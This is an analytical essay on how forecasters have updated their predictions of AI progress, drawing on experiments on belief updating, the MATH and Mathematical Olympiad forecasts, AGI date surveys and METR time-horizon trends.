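Yudkowsky's side can answer that an AI doesn't need good taste in philosophy to speed up AI research. This is partly right, but the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Suppose checkable work takes up 70% of a researcher's time and AI reduces that time to nothing. The other 30% remains, so research becomes at most 3.3 times faster. If AI then halves the time for the remaining work, the limit doubles to 6.7 times. Once the checkable work is nearly automatic, a forecaster should watch progress on judgement closely, because even modest progress can then speed up research a great deal.

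Forecasting world events is one kind of judgement with a longer record. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasters with professionals on Metaculus. A score of zero means the two did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI forecaster.

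The forecasting results are some evidence that progress extends beyond tasks with instant feedback, because a forecast can take months to resolve. But every forecasting question eventually gets a definite answer, and developers can test their systems on questions that have already resolved. Nobody can score a research direction or a philosophical argument that way. The results should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of AI progress more for judgements that events will eventually settle than for judgements that stay contested.

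The Riemann proof adds little to either estimate, because people have now measured these abilities directly. It should move forecasts most for abilities that are closely linked to proving theorems but have few direct tests, such as long searches for better algorithms or for flaws in cryptography. To forecast how well AI will design AI tests, a forecaster learns more from METR's next scores than from any theorem.

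## How forecasters have updated in practice

Psychologists have found that people react too little to new evidence in some experiments and too much in others. A forecaster who knows which error is more likely in her situation can correct for it.

### Experiments on updating

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed in 1992 that both errors have the same cause. People pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how reliable it is. For example, in a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the writer's credibility is weight. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) summarises the experiments. In some of them, people saw a sample of results from a process with two outcomes, such as coin flips, and judged the probability of a hypothesis about the process. They were too confident when the sample was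 small and lopsided, and not confident enough when it was large and only slightly uneven.

Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but nobody knows which side. By Bayes' rule, 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence of a bias towards heads than four heads in five, even though the shorter series looks more convincing. As in the Deep Blue match, only the winning margin counts. Heads lead by four in the long series and by three in the short one, so the probability of a bias towards heads is 97% after the long series and 93% after the short one.

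Deep Blue's six-game match against Kasparov resembled the short series, and the Swedish chess ratings resembled the long one. The theory predicts that people will update too much on the match and too little on the ratings.

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) studied how people decide whether something has changed. A computer drew balls from an urn of mostly red balls, but before each draw it might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. The 40 participants knew the chance of a switch (between 2% and 20% before each draw) and the contents of both urns. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had already happened.

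The correct response to a blue ball depends heavily on the setting. If the urns are 60% and 40% blue and the chance of a switch is 2%, a blue ball on the first draw should raise the probability of a switch to only 3%. If the urns are 90% and 10% blue and the chance of a switch is 20%, the same draw should raise it to 69%. Participants adjusted for these differences, but not nearly enough. They underreacted most when switches were common and the balls were informative, and were most likely to overreact when switches were rare and the balls provided little information.

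This pattern is relative, and the typical participant in the first experiment underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. Practice reduced the problem early in the session but didn't remove it.

Augenblick and colleagues tested more directly how people respond to evidence of different strengths. They showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. When the decks were almost the same, people treated the card as about twice as informative as it was. A card that should have moved them from 50% to 52% would have moved them to about 54%. When the decks were very different, people updated too little.

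The same thing happened when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the final result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock options also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. The explanation is that people usually know which way to update but not how far, so they update by a moderate amount whatever the evidence. This explanation assumes that people notice the evidence and can tell which direction it supports. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* adds that the pattern can break down when people neglect several features of the evidence at once.

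### What the best geopolitical forecasters did

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of updating outside the laboratory, analysed 515 forecasters and 481 questions from a four-year tournament on world politics. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, and those who made large, infrequent ones were less accurate than average by about the same amount. The average update was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, the top 2% of each season, averaged 11 points per update and made more than twice as many updates.

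The study found that making everyone's updates 30% smaller would have made their final forecasts up to 4% less accurate. Larger updates would have improved the final forecasts of 65% of the participants, though the average gain was tiny. People who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were good, so they had less to correct. An hour of training, which included how to find base rates, made forecasters more accurate and their updates 12% smaller, even though it didn't advise them to make small updates.

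Atanasov and colleagues also applied the Bayesian test for excess movement and found that forecasts moved too much on average. Forecasters can both overreact and underreact on the same question, by reacting to unimportant news along the way and still ending up too far from the answer.

Frequent updating does not always indicate accuracy. Open Philanthropy's review of AI forecasts on Metaculus cites an earlier finding that accuracy was worse on questions with more updates. This doesn't contradict the tournament results, which compared forecasters on the same questions. Forecasters may update often on an AI question because surprising things keep happening, which also makes the question hard to forecast.

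### Which of these settings AI resembles

Major evidence arrives more often in AI than in most of geopolitics. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials, where data come out in a few very informative steps. A new frontier model is more like a trial result than a day of diplomatic news. A forecaster who makes only small updates to AI forecasts may therefore be ignoring evidence, even if small updates would have worked well for her on elections.

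The experiments suggest that forecasters are more likely to underreact when predicting next year's benchmark score and to overreact when predicting the date of AGI. A benchmark score is a precise measurement, and the pace of AI progress has changed several times. Massey and Wu found the most underreaction under those conditions. AGI is a distant outcome, and one benchmark score or match is weak evidence of when it will arrive, much as a basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win the game. The comparison is loose because participants in the urn experiment knew the chance of a switch, while AI forecasters have to guess it.

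### The MATH forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress on four benchmarks from the forecasting platform Hypermind. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many school and professional subjects. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems.

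| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI that reviewed these forecasts in 2023, the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's model Minerva reached 50.3% on the day the forecasts were due to be scored, so the forecasters would have looked much more accurate if the question had closed a day earlier.

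The prizes came to only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be. But better-paid forecasters also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did.

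"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had given a reason for pessimism. It found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better methods. Better methods arrived within 18 months. Minerva was trained on a large amount of mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning in steps, and chose the answer it reached most often.

A base rate would have helped. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. One case justifies giving such a jump on MATH much more than a negligible chance, though it doesn't justify a forecast of 50%. As with Go, few people had yet tried hard, so the low scores were weak evidence that the task was difficult.

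#### The next round

Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, two weeks after Minerva's result. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports how they turned out. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly faster progress. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did.

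A forecaster in July 2022 had to decide whether Minerva's result was a one-time jump in scores or the start of faster progress. Percentage scores can't rise past 100, so changes are easier to compare using the odds of a right answer. The Hypermind forecasters had originally expected MATH scores to rise from 12.7% in June 2022 to 21% a year later, which would multiply the odds by 1.8. The actual jump from 6.9% to 50.3% multiplied them by almost 14.

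| Assumption after Minerva | Forecast for June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Level jump: the originally expected gain follows | 65% |
| Change of slope: the whole jump repeats | 93% |
| Actual result | 69.6% |

The level jump came much closer. A forecaster who moved her starting point to 50% and raised her expected rate of progress only a little would have done well. Over a longer period, the old rate was also too slow. It implies 88% by June 2025, but Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The Hypermind forecasters had originally expected 52% by mid-2025.

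Other groups updated less. Hypermind's second forecast for MMLU had a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%. The actual result was again far outside the predicted range.

Some superforecasters in a separate tournament seem to have missed Minerva altogether, a problem that no formula for updating can correct. In their first forecasts, around July 2022, they put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, when the record was already 50.3%. Their later forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt suggests that some had run out of time, and that the experts may have looked better just because they heard about the result sooner.

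### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Participants in that tournament also made forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, making their forecasts between June and October 2022. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened by mid-2025.

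| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In their 2021 debate, Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by the 2025 contest, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold.

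Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should double the odds of Yudkowsky's general view against Christiano's. They had agreed beforehand to count a gold as that much evidence, or one bit. If no AI had reached gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10%. Both thought the result unlikely, so it is also evidence that both had underestimated AI progress in mathematics.

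Forecasters had several chances to update before the contest. After Minerva, the expected wait on Metaculus for an AI gold medal fell from about ten years to seven, a large change, but the forecast date was still four years too late. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. One trader on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* responded, "It's over". Yet at some point after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models that September, the market's probability of gold by the end of 2025 was still only 45%.

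The 45% forecast looks too low, because the systems needed only one more point and their developers had another year. But the 2024 systems had taken up to three days on some problems, while students get four and a half hours for three problems. Traders may also have worried about how strictly the market would apply its rules. A single success can't show that 45% was wrong, though the earlier 2.3% is much harder to defend.

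### How published AGI dates have moved

AGI forecasts haven't resolved yet, so they can't be scored, but their histories show how forecasters responded to demonstrations. The table gives median dates, and the Metaculus figures are approximate.

| Forecast | Period | Change in date | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey: machines outperform people at every task | 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | 1 year closer |
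| The same question | 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | 13 years closer |
| AI Impacts survey: machines can do every occupation | 2022 to 2023 | 2164 to 2116 | 48 years closer |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | 2020 to late 2024 | 2070 to 2031 | 39 years closer |
| The same question | Late 2024 to early 2026 | 2031 to 2033 | 2 years later |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: AGI | April to November 2025 | 2028 to about 2030 | 2 years later |
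| AI Futures Project: fully automated AI research | By November 2026 | To 2027 | Closer |

#### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about when AI will reach various milestones. Its main forecast is the year by which they see a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AlphaGo beat the world's top Go players and OpenAI introduced GPT-3, but that forecast moved only one year earlier. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

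Part of this was probably a late reaction to earlier progress, since GPT-3 had been available for two years by the 2022 survey. But researchers also underestimated the progress that came next. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2022 respondents expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay or to answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. The 2016 respondents had been reasonably accurate on average, though they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language.

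The 13-year change is also smaller than the effect of the question's wording. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, but in 2023 the researchers' dates for these two milestones were 69 years apart. Researchers whose answers depend so much on wording don't have a firm date in mind, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

#### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

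The Metaculus date moved about 39 years earlier in under five years, and later moved back by about two. The reversal was small by comparison, so there is little sign that forecasters had overreacted to GPT-3 and its successors. The steady movement in one direction does not prove they underreacted, since the same years brought much new evidence. But the early forecasts now look poor, because a crowd that gave AGI by the 2030s a fair chance in 2020 would not have needed to move so far.

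The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed direction more quickly. When its *AI 2027* scenario came out in April 2025, lead author Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his median. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group then moved its dates earlier in early 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6, and again in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The forecasts are for slightly different milestones, but the two 2026 changes more than reversed the 2025 delay.

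This could be overreaction, first to a dull half-year and then to a dramatic one, but the moves are small for someone whose uncertainty covers many years. With a standard deviation of five years, a move of two years one way and three the other is about half the movement expected under the Bayesian test before the answer is known. The group also had different evidence each time, and METR's assessment was much more direct evidence than any public demonstration.

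Something similar happened with METR's time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted that the horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months and predicted a return to the old seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. Commenters worried, as usual, about noise, and one pointed out that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time had stayed close to a straight line. These were good reasons for caution, but in November METR still found a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared yet.

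Forecasters who underestimated AI progress have sometimes also overestimated how wrong they were. *Hurtling through 2026*, by the Planned Obsolescence author, reviews predictions from January 2026. By early March, the prediction for time horizons already seemed too low. Another prediction was that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In the summer, news of AI proving dozens of theorems led the author to decide that this one had clearly failed, but after checking the details, the author found the case more ambiguous.

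### Where the errors came from

Forecasters' largest errors came from the trend line they started with, before there was any demonstration to react to. In 2021, forecasters predicting scores on the MATH benchmark extended a slow trend that assumed existing methods, and they underestimated the chance of better ones. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Forecasters who expected spending to stay that low could not have predicted the models' abilities well.

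Updating too little made some of these errors last longer. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU scores twice in a row, and some superforecasters failed to anticipate Minerva's results. Just days before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, the expected date for a proof on Metaculus was still 2035. These cases fit the experiments, in which people underreact to strong evidence in unstable settings.

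Clear cases of updating too much are less common. The best candidates are the forecast AGI dates that moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The experiments would lead us to expect overreaction here, because a single release is weak evidence about a distant event. Nobody knows yet which of those dates was best. Some overreactions may also be missing from the record, since few people notice when a prediction of rapid progress in robotics fails. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

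Recent benchmark forecasts suggest that people can learn. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts from a survey at the start of 2025 with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
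| Cybench: cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast is the most instructive because OpenAI's o3 had just raised the record from 2% to 24%. Forecasters took that jump seriously without expecting another as large, and their median forecast was less than one point from the result. Five benchmarks are too few to show that the old bias has gone, and all five measure skills that companies were working hard to improve. Forecasters have much less practice predicting abilities that aren't tested every few months.
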